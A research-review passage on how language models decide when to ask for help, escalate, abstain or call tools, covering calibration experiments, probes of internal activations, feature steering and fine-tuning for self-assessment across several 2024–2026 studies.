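An engineer can have an outside program decide when a model should ask for help, instead of training the model to decide. You and colleagues tested this on 2,000 trivia questions. Eight models could answer alone or use a tool call to consult a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whose stated accuracy was 64%. The researchers stored each model's answers without tools and the larger model's answers. They then compared the models' own decisions about when to consult the larger model with those of an outside program that applied the expected-score rule. Both policies chose between the same stored answers, so any difference in score came from the decisions about when to consult.

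The outside rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own decisions, averaged over 18 conditions. The rule used the model's calibrated confidence on each question, so the result seems to show that self-knowledge helped.

In a control experiment, however, the gains were at least as large without question-level confidence, at 0.185 to 0.276 points per question. The researchers replaced the confidence in each question with the model's average accuracy on an earlier set of questions. This version treats every question in a condition the same, so it consults the larger model on all of them or none. For a model that is right 45% of the time, it would consult whenever the penalty for waiting was below 0.19 points.

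In this experiment, the models could get most of the available gain without predicting which questions they would miss. It came from comparing the helper's average accuracy with the model's and not asking for help when it was too expensive. An engineer can do both with a small test set.

Despite this result, question-level self-knowledge may still be useful in other settings. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the costs were so large that the rule makes the same choice on every question, however confident the model is. The larger model may also have missed many of the same questions as the smaller ones. If so, low confidence would suggest that the helper was likely to fail too, and asking about those questions would gain less than the rule assumes. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the helper was equally good on every question, so asking about the right ones made a large difference.

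*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a way to find out beforehand how much routing could improve accuracy. It compares the accuracy of a hypothetical perfect router, which always makes the correct choice between a small and a large model, with that of using the large model every time. The difference can only come from questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. If there are few of these, no confidence signal can improve accuracy much, though it could still save money. The paper also compares real routers with a random choice of the same number of questions, the same control as in the earlier example.

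Outside rules, however, depend on good confidence estimates. Moon had models answer only when a rescaled confidence score exceeded a threshold. This worked well when the rescaling was based on questions like those in the test. When Moon rescaled the scores using one set of trivia questions and applied them to another set about less popular subjects, the rule could do worse than never answering. *CATWAY* (2026) nevertheless proposes an outside rule for robots, in which a gate uses the language model's confidence to decide before each action whether to go ahead. It argues this partly on the grounds that telling a model the costs is not a reliable substitute.

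### Escalating a decision to a person

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), an earlier study that You and colleagues cite, found large differences between models when the helper was a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions based on real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate (pass the decision to a person).

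If a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate whenever it has less than a 75% chance of being right. At exactly 75%, acting has an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as escalating.

To separate the decision to escalate from the models' beliefs about themselves, the researchers told the models how accurate a simple rule had been on similar cases. For example, a prompt might say that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. All eight models escalated less as this accuracy rose. Using prompts that stated no costs, the researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the model is certain to be right.

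These thresholds did not follow model size or family. Mixtral 8x7B escalated often even though it had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%. The researchers inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated when it received no accuracy figure, so the estimates are less direct than a confidence score. Averages could also hide large errors on individual tasks. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

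DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for escalating. They also varied how much the models could reason before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
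| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 cases each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but stating the costs and allowing reasoning together had a large effect in both models. You et al. turned reasoning off in their main experiments, so those results may understate what the same models could do with reasoning on.

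Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation, and it made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But when they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model usually made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and applied the rule to that. In the terms used earlier, the training had improved the model's control (how it uses an estimate of its accuracy) but not its monitoring (how it produces one).

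### Stated penalties for wrong answers

Declining to answer is a simpler decision than asking for help, because the model doesn't have to assess a helper. Several studies found that models also respond weakly to the stakes when making this decision. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as effectively "penalty-blind" when a prompt states a penalty for errors. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalties rose, even when told to use their confidence to decide. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, so the failure seems to lie in how they decide whether to answer.

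Moon's experiments separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effect of the stakes it describes. The prompt gave partial credit for declining, so a model should have answered only if its chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 75%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 20% to 91% when the prompt included a line telling it to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

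These models already declined so often that they had little room to decline more. But four other models that declined only 38% to 66% of questions hardly responded to the threshold either. A model can look cautious because of one line in its prompt, even if it isn't weighing its confidence against the stakes.

Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers without a stated probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made a difference of only about three percentage points in how often they declined.

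The most capable models may do better. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. At the higher thresholds, however, they would still have scored more by declining every question.

### Why models ask when it costs them

Poor arithmetic is part of the explanation. On the numerical problems, the models often couldn't combine an accuracy and a cost into a decision, and reasoning helps with this kind of step. Similarly, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) found that even frontier models failed a test of modelling their own mental states unless they could write out their reasoning first.

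But trouble with arithmetic can't fully explain these results. When You and colleagues stated the expected score from asking, all seven models still asked more after a small penalty for asking was introduced. And a model can avoid the guaranteed loss just by noticing that a penalty of 1.5 points is more than the 1 point an answer can earn. All seven could compare two numbers when that was the whole task, but they failed to make the comparison, or to act on it, when they also had a question to answer.

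Prompt wording also affects how often models ask for help. In a version with no points penalty for asking, telling models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised requests by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points in five of the seven models, even though it didn't change the value of asking. In the trivia experiment, the researchers described the wait as a server delay. Phi-4-mini asked on 68.6% of questions with no delay, 29.7% with a 20-second delay and 70.8% with a 150-second delay, when every request lost points. Mentioning a wait may draw attention to the expert, which would help explain why introducing a penalty often increased requests.

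The answer format could have inflated some rates, because consulting the expert was always option 5 in the main experiment and a model may favour a particular digit. Gemma-4-E4B-it asked on 56.0% of trials there at the highest waiting cost, but on 12.3% of a set of science questions for which the researchers rotated the labels and the expert was 80% accurate. The questions and conditions also differed, so the labels may not be responsible for the drop. Labels also can't explain the results of the trivia experiment, in which models asked through a tool call. Five of the eight models still asked on more than 5% of questions when every request lost at least half a point, and Gemma asked on 90.3%.

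Trained helpfulness is harder to assess as an explanation. Developers train assistants to give correct answers, so a model might prioritize a right answer over its score and keep asking for help even when asking lowers that score. This would explain the requests that guaranteed a loss. But such a model should ask much more often when the expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, and the seven models' requests hardly increased.

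The wider evidence also counts against a general habit of deferring to experts. OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate in Ackerman's game. In *Nudgeability*, reasoning models could consult an expert that was free and, according to the prompt, always correct, but they answered 19% to 96% of the questions alone. With ordinary tools, they asked more often about questions they would miss, but typically by only 5.6 percentage points. However, training might encourage one model to answer and another to ask, as Ackerman suspects.

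To test this, researchers could compare versions of the same model from different stages of training. Moon did so for declining to answer. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four model families between the first stage of assistant training and the next, in which models learn from preferences between replies. But the models' scores under the stated rule improved. You and colleagues did not make such a comparison for requests for help, so their results don't show how much of the excess asking comes from training a model to be helpful.

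## Signals of missing knowledge inside the model

A model that asks for help on the wrong questions may lack information about what it doesn't know, or it may have that information and fail to use it. Because its choices can look the same in both cases, researchers have examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token, to see whether they differ between questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

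### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 questions. For each one, she records the activations at a particular layer when the model reaches the end of the question, and whether its answer turned out to be right. She then trains a probe to predict the errors from the activations:

probability of an error = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, often several thousand numbers, and *w* contains one weight for each of them. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the predictions fit the recorded errors as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions, because a probe with thousands of weights could have memorised the training questions.

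If a probe trained to detect a model's errors also works on new questions, the model's activations contain information about its errors. But the probe is a separate program, and the model's later layers may not use the information it detects. Ferrara's probes, for example, detected interventions that the models themselves couldn't report.

A probe that predicts a model's errors may also rely partly on something that merely correlates with them, such as how hard questions are in general. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained probes on 60 models and found that they could predict a maths problem's difficulty rating from the activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used the same activations, recorded before the model began its answer, to train one kind of probe to predict how hard people find a problem and another to predict how often the model itself would succeed.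 Both did better than predictions from the problem's wording or length, but human difficulty was easier to predict from the activations than the model's own success rate.

One way to check is to test the probe on a different kind of question. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions and compared it with a classifier given only a numerical summary of each question's text. The text classifier was slightly better on new trivia questions, but the probe transferred better to every other question set except GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. So the probe used information that the text classifier could not extract from the wording. That information could still have been about the question's difficulty, because a language model may estimate how obscure a question is better than a simple classifier can.

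To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and watch what the model does.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The best causal evidence concerns names and comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the names in between. They searched the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often correspond to recognisable topics.

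Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them did this for all four types of name. One feature responded to LeBron James and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to an invented player called Wilson Brown, "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The unknown-name features were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

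Ferrando and colleagues then used activation steering on the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so the model could no longer represent this feature, it declined far less often than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

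The features also affected the model's recall. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and some carry facts about a named person or thing to the point where the answer begins. These fact-carrying heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced their attention to known names.

This is good evidence of both monitoring and control, because the features track what the model can recall and changing them changes whether it answers. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in Gemma before assistant training, so that training seems to have connected an existing signal to the decision to decline. However, to get these effects they had to add vectors about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

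"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default when a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because the name was unfamiliar and nothing suppressed the default. It answered "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make it decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

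Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes answered incorrectly when it recognised a name but lacked the relevant facts. For example, it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Some of the model's features for familiar names were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The Suez Canal is a very familiar name, so this kind of signal would encourage the model to answer and would not flag "1859" as doubtful.

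Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal closer to the specific answer. In the assistant version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, one feature's activation just before the answer began predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This evidence is correlational, so the feature may or may not affect what the model does.

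### When a model needs a tool

When a model lacks knowledge, it can decline to answer or call a tool, and a signal that controls one response may not control the other. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls in four models. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

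Earlier studies usually labelled a question as needing a tool or not, regardless of which model was answering. Cheng and colleagues measured the need for each model by having it answer every question 10 times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then gave the model the tool and recorded whether it called it. A mismatch occurred when the model skipped a necessary call or made an unnecessary one.

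The table restates their counts as rates.

| Model | Questions | Tool necessary | Calls when necessary | Calls when unnecessary | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 14.5% | 75.8% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 20.9% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 40.6% | 25.8% | 14.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arithmetic | 52.1% | 25.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% |
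| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 26.3% | 32.1% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 31.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 27.9% | 43.0% | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TruthfulQA | 27.2% | 26.1% | 17.5% | 32.8% |

Mismatch ranged from 26.5% to 54.0% on arithmetic, and all four models fell between 30.8% and 41.8% on TruthfulQA. These figures understate how well the models targeted their tool calls. In seven of the eight rows, the model called the tool more often when it was necessary than when it wasn't. Qwen3-8B has a high mismatch on arithmetic mostly because it used the calculator on nearly half of the many problems it could reliably solve without it.

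A model that never called a tool would have a mismatch equal to the share of questions for which a tool was necessary. In all but one row, that share is lower than the actual mismatch. A model could therefore usually score better on this measure by getting no help from tools, so the mismatch is not a good guide to the quality of the final answers.

The definition of necessity is also strict, because the calculator counts as necessary if the model fails even once in 10 runs. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at least once. When Cheng and colleagues changed the number of runs, the average share of arithmetic problems that required a tool was 26.2% with 5 runs and 34.7% with 15.

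### From recognising a need to acting on it

Cheng and colleagues next trained two kinds of probe for each model. The need probe predicted whether a tool was necessary, and the action probe predicted whether the model would call one. The researchers trained each kind at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question.

They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a probe that always predicted "unnecessary" for Qwen3-8B's arithmetic problems would be right about 86% of the time without using the activations.

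The action probes reached 0.4 or more at most positions. The need probes did so in many of the middle and late layers on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. The difference persisted in a later test on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the need probe reached 0.4 at 86% of positions on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and Cheng and colleagues measured the angle between the need direction and the action direction. On arithmetic, the two were partly aligned in some middle layers of the Qwen models. In all the models, they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, where the model computes its next token. Changing the activations along one direction there barely changes the score along the other. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the information about need doesn't reach the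 decision to call a tool.

Orthogonal directions are weaker evidence than they seem, though. The models' tool calls often didn't match their needs, so probes that predict calls and needs should point in different directions whatever the cause. The model could also use information about need in the middle layers and no longer require it by the final ones.

Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's prediction at the last token and layer as what the model had recognised. To locate the errors, they compared whether each question required a tool, what the probe predicted, and what the model did. For both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, most errors occurred between the prediction and the action, which they call the knowing-doing gap. For example, the probe correctly predicted from the activations that a tool was necessary, but the model answered without one. Many of these errors occurred even when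 the probe's prediction had very high confidence.

They also tested whether a need probe could improve the models' decisions. Software forced a tool call when the probe predicted a need and blocked calls otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch from 41.58% to 9.42%. The last column below comes from the full question sets, so it is only approximately comparable.

| Model | Questions | Model decides | Probe decides | Never call a tool |
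|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

On arithmetic, blocking every tool call would have achieved most of the reduction for Qwen3-8B. The probe's contribution is much clearer for Llama, for which never calling a tool would have been slightly worse than letting the model decide.

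### Whether the model knows what the probe knows

The knowing-doing gap depends on the need probe detecting something the model has recognised. But Cheng and colleagues trained the probe on the need labels, so it would learn to predict need from any useful information in the activations, whether or not the model treats that information as a sign that it needs help.

The method used to locate the errors can't test this assumption, because any equally accurate predictor would give the same result, even a program with no access to the model's activations. When the probe controlled the calls, the remaining mismatch was the probe's own error rate, which was 9.42% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic. Failures of recognition can therefore account for at most 9.42 points of the original 41.58, and the other 32 or more must appear in the step from recognition to action.

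Cheng and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems from 13 templates, which range from sums like 21 + 59 to products like 867 × 671 and chains of up to 39 numbers. A program that counted the digits and operators could probably predict fairly well which problems a small model fails. If the program predicted that 867 × 671 required a calculator and the model didn't use one, that wouldn't show that the model had known it needed help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of arithmetic is visible in the expression itself, and suggest that this is why the need for a tool was easier to read from the activations there than on TruthfulQA. Comparing their results with those of a classifier given only the expression would show how much the activations add.

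Their steering experiment tested only the action probe. Moving the activations along its direction reversed 94.5% to 100% of the mistaken decisions on arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on TruthfulQA, so this direction affects tool calls. They did not steer along the need direction because no output directly shows what a model has recognised, and they accept that the evidence from the need probe remains correlational. Steering along it could still have been informative. If strengthening the need signal had produced more tool calls, as strengthening the unknown-name feature produced more refusals, that would have shown that the model uses the signal. No change could have meant either that the model represents the need without acting on it or that the signal does not represent need in the model at all.

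Asking the models directly gave worse results than the probes. In another experiment, each model first answered "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool. On arithmetic, these answers correlated with actual need at only 0.07 to 0.23. Llama 3.1 8B said it didn't need a tool for any TruthfulQA question, and then never searched. Asking the question also changed 18% to 49% of the models' decisions about tools. On arithmetic, the models usually acted in line with the answer they had just written. This supports the earlier suspicion that writing a sentence such as "let me check" can cause a check instead of reporting a reason for one.

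### The earlier MeCo trigger

In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also used a probe to control tool calls, in a method called MeCo. They built the probe from pairs of prompts, one instructing the model to show strong awareness of its own abilities and the other weak awareness, rather than from the model's record of right and wrong answers. They then found the direction in which its activations differed most consistently between the two.

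The model first answers "yes" or "no" to whether it needs a tool, and the probe scores the activations at that word. Correct "yes" answers tended to have higher scores than incorrect ones, while correct "no" answers tended to have lower scores. MeCo therefore uses a separate threshold for each answer and can reverse a "yes" that scores too low or a "no" that scores too high.

Li and colleagues compared MeCo with the model's plain answer and with a simpler method that sets a threshold on the probability of "yes". The results below are for Llama 3 8B. Metatool is an existing benchmark of requests, only some of which require a tool. In the retrieval test, the model must decide whether a question requires a search.

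| Test | Plain answer | Threshold on "yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metatool, short prompt | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Metatool, prompt with reasons and examples | 61.9% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| Metatool, short prompt, after fine-tuning | 80.8% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Retrieval test | 63.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |

The probe added a lot in the first test and little in the others. On the retrieval test, almost all of the improvement came from choosing a better threshold.

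MeCo's tests also provide less evidence about self-knowledge than Cheng and colleagues' experiment does, because the correct decision about whether to use a tool is the same for every model. In the retrieval test, the questions that required a search came from recent news, and those that didn't were about facts such as the Earth's orbit around the Sun. A person who had never used the model could sort most of them. Li and colleagues measured how well a model identifies the kinds of request that usually require a tool. This is useful to an engineer, but a model can do it without predicting which questions it would get wrong.

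### What trained self-assessment tracks

A model that learns to predict its own errors may rely on a sense of what it knows or on experience of which questions it tends to miss. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found evidence of both. They trained 10 open-weight models, each with a probe at the end of the network, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of the training.

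For each question, Yax and colleagues compared the model's trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Output consistency measures how strongly the model favours some options over others:

consistency = 1 − *H* ÷ log *M*

*M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's answer, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Consistency is therefore 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

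Suppose the Suez question has four options, and the model gives 97% to 1859 and 1% to each of the others, including the correct answer, 1869. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. The model's confidence will be low if it tracks accuracy and high if it tracks consistency.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the test questions. Part of this difference could come from the change in method, since the first figure uses a written percentage and the second uses the probe.

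On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence tracked accuracy (a correlation of 0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). The test problems there were easy multiplications that closely resembled problems in the training set. The order reversed on medical questions from new specialties, where the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was highly confident on many medical questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% it could get by guessing.

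Other tests fit this pattern. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the academic and medical questions. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency. On the academic and medical questions, confidence began to track consistency early in training. The models later learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, but this did not carry over to new topics.

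One possible explanation is that the probe at the end of the network reads consistency from the answer the model is about to give. Yax and colleagues checked this by retraining the models with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the models largely lost the ability to track accuracy on arithmetic. But they still tracked consistency, so the signal doesn't come only from the final output.

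Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, which in Hampton's terms relies on public information. A teacher who has marked a student's work can predict which topics the student will find hard, and a model can learn to make similar predictions about itself from its training results.

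This is another reason to be careful with Cheng and colleagues' result on arithmetic. They trained their need probe on the model's results on the same 13 kinds of problem they later used to test it. The probe may have learned which kinds of problem the model fails, in which case its predictions would not show that the model itself contains this information. Testing the probe on new kinds of problem would help show whether this happened.

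A first-person signal generalises better, but it can't reveal a confident error. If a model has learned a false date as firmly as a true one, its internal state may be the same for both. Yona and colleagues' "honest mistakes" are errors of this kind. Yax and colleagues suggest that human confidence may have the same limit. They cite a study in which people's confidence in what they had seen depended more on how consistent their judgments were than on how accurate those judgments were.

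Yax and colleagues tested fairly small models that answered without written reasoning. Reasoning before answering might reveal a conflict between the favoured answer and other information stored in the model. They also trained copies of the models only to predict accuracy, so the copies could no longer answer questions. The results concern what training can extract from a model, and a model in ordinary use may not use the same signals.

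### Asking separately for the answer and the self-assessment

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, also trained models to assess their knowledge, but kept them able to answer. They gave a model each trivia question in two separate sessions. In one, the model answered the question, and in the other, it replied "yes" or "no" to whether it knew the answer. Neither session included the reply from the other, so the model couldn't make its self-assessment agree with an answer it had already written.

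The obvious way to score the replies is to count how often they match, with "yes" on questions the model gets right and "no" on those it gets wrong. But a model that gets 90% of the questions right can score 90% by always replying "yes". Park and colleagues therefore used a measure called type 2 *d*′:

type 2 *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model replies "yes" on questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it does so on questions it gets wrong. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that always replies "yes" has the same rate on both kinds of question, so doing this does not raise its score.

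Three closed models, all since replaced by newer ones, illustrate the difference. The "yes" rates follow from the figures Park and colleagues report.

| Model | Questions right | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Replies that match | Type 2 *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

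Gemini 3 Flash has the most matching replies but the lowest *d*′, because it replied "yes" when asked if it knew the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong. Replying "yes" every time would have raised its matches to 92.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the fewest matches because it often replied "no" on questions it could answer, but its replies better distinguished the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

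If a model's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers, type 2 *d*′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A value of 0.95 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. If the curves have different shapes, a general tendency to reply "yes" can still affect the score. Type 2 *d*′ also doesn't correct for how good the model is at the task, which the ratio based on meta-*d*′ is meant to do.

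Park and colleagues trained five small open models with ESMA, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the model's weights towards those of the best performers. A copy earned one point for a right answer and one for an accurate self-assessment, so it couldn't gain by answering wrongly on purpose and then reporting that it didn't know the answer. Across the five models, type 2 *d*′ rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02.

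Some of this improvement carried over from self-assessment to behaviour. In another test, the models could reply "I don't know" instead of answering, an option they hadn't practised in training. The share of questions on which Qwen2.5 3B chose correctly between answering and abstaining rose from 59.9% to 78.1%. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions gained less, about 12 and 7 points. Because Park and colleagues measured only the share of correct choices, part of the gain could come from abstaining at a better overall rate.

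To test whether the models were just reacting to familiar wording, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events. Its accuracy on the whole set rose from 1.5% to 51.6%, but its *d*′ stayed low, at 0.20. After they trained its self-assessment only on ordinary trivia, its *d*′ on the invented events rose to 0.65. Familiarity from earlier training can't explain this, because the events were new to the model. But studying a question might itself have made it seem familiar, and comparing two copies that had learned different halves would not rule this out.

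The improvement Park and colleagues found may be compatible with Yax and colleagues' finding that accuracy tracking stays close to the training data. A model that has learned an invented fact will probably give the same answer each time, while its guesses on untaught questions will probably vary. A signal based on consistency would separate taught from untaught questions and could produce the improvement. Teaching the model some false answers as thoroughly as the true ones would help test this explanation. If its self-assessment follows consistency, it should rate the false answers as known too.

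## Experiments that alter confidence

A signal can predict a decision without causing it. If a model tends to decline to answer when a probe finds low confidence, the low confidence may cause the decision, or the obscurity of the question may cause both. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the confidence signal while keeping the question the same.

Most of the interventions described so far changed something other than confidence. Tsui's steering changed how a model treated an error in its own reply, and You and colleagues' activation patching changed the terms of a consultation. Cheng and colleagues read the signal behind their knowing-doing gap but did not alter it. Two studies from 2026 come closer to altering confidence. One changed a model's internal activations, and the other changed what a model's reasoning says about its confidence.

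### Confidence and the option to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment with 1,000 factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each question had four options: the right answer, a similar wrong answer, a less similar wrong answer and one unrelated to the question.

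In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen option, rescaled using a separate set of questions to match the model's accuracy. The prompt didn't mention abstaining, so this score could not simply reflect a decision to abstain. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

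The second phase used the same questions but added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt urged caution and said that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

To test whether the earlier confidence scores predicted abstention, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

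probability of abstaining = σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × confidence + *b*₂ × ease)

The function σ converts the total to a probability, as it does in a probe. Ease is the share of 20 attempts on which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. For Gemma 3 27B, the fitted values were 2.69 for *b*₀, −5.57 for *b*₁ and −0.84 for *b*₂. On a question of average ease (0.66), these values give Gemma a 61% chance of abstaining if its confidence is 0.3, 34% if it is 0.5 and 15% if it is 0.7.

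GPT-4o's success rate is public information for Gemma in Hampton's sense, because it comes from another model. Gemma's own confidence still predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for this rate. But the control is incomplete, because the two models' success rates correlated at only 0.44 across questions.

The researchers also controlled for two other possible influences on abstention. The first was a retrieval score, which measured how closely Wikipedia search results matched the question, in case models abstain when information is hard to find. The second was the question's wording, summarised as ten numbers that captured cues such as its topic. When all the predictors were included in one statistical model, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on GPT-4o's abstention as any other predictor.

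These controls make it less likely that GPT-4o was only following surface cues, but they don't rule it out. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, and the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the full summaries of the questions' wording.

Gemma's activations just before its answer in the first phase helped predict whether it would abstain in the second, even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence and the other cues. This extra information didn't seem to be knowledge of which answers were right, because a probe trained to predict correctness from the same activations added almost nothing to the prediction of abstention.

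### Steering Gemma's confidence

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested causation by steering activations in Gemma 3 27B. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt for 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then computed a vector by subtracting the average low-confidence activations from the average high-confidence ones. On 500 other questions, they added this vector to the model's activations to raise its confidence or subtracted the vector to lower its confidence.

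Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these results, because opposite vectors had opposite effects and the change grew steadily with steering strength.

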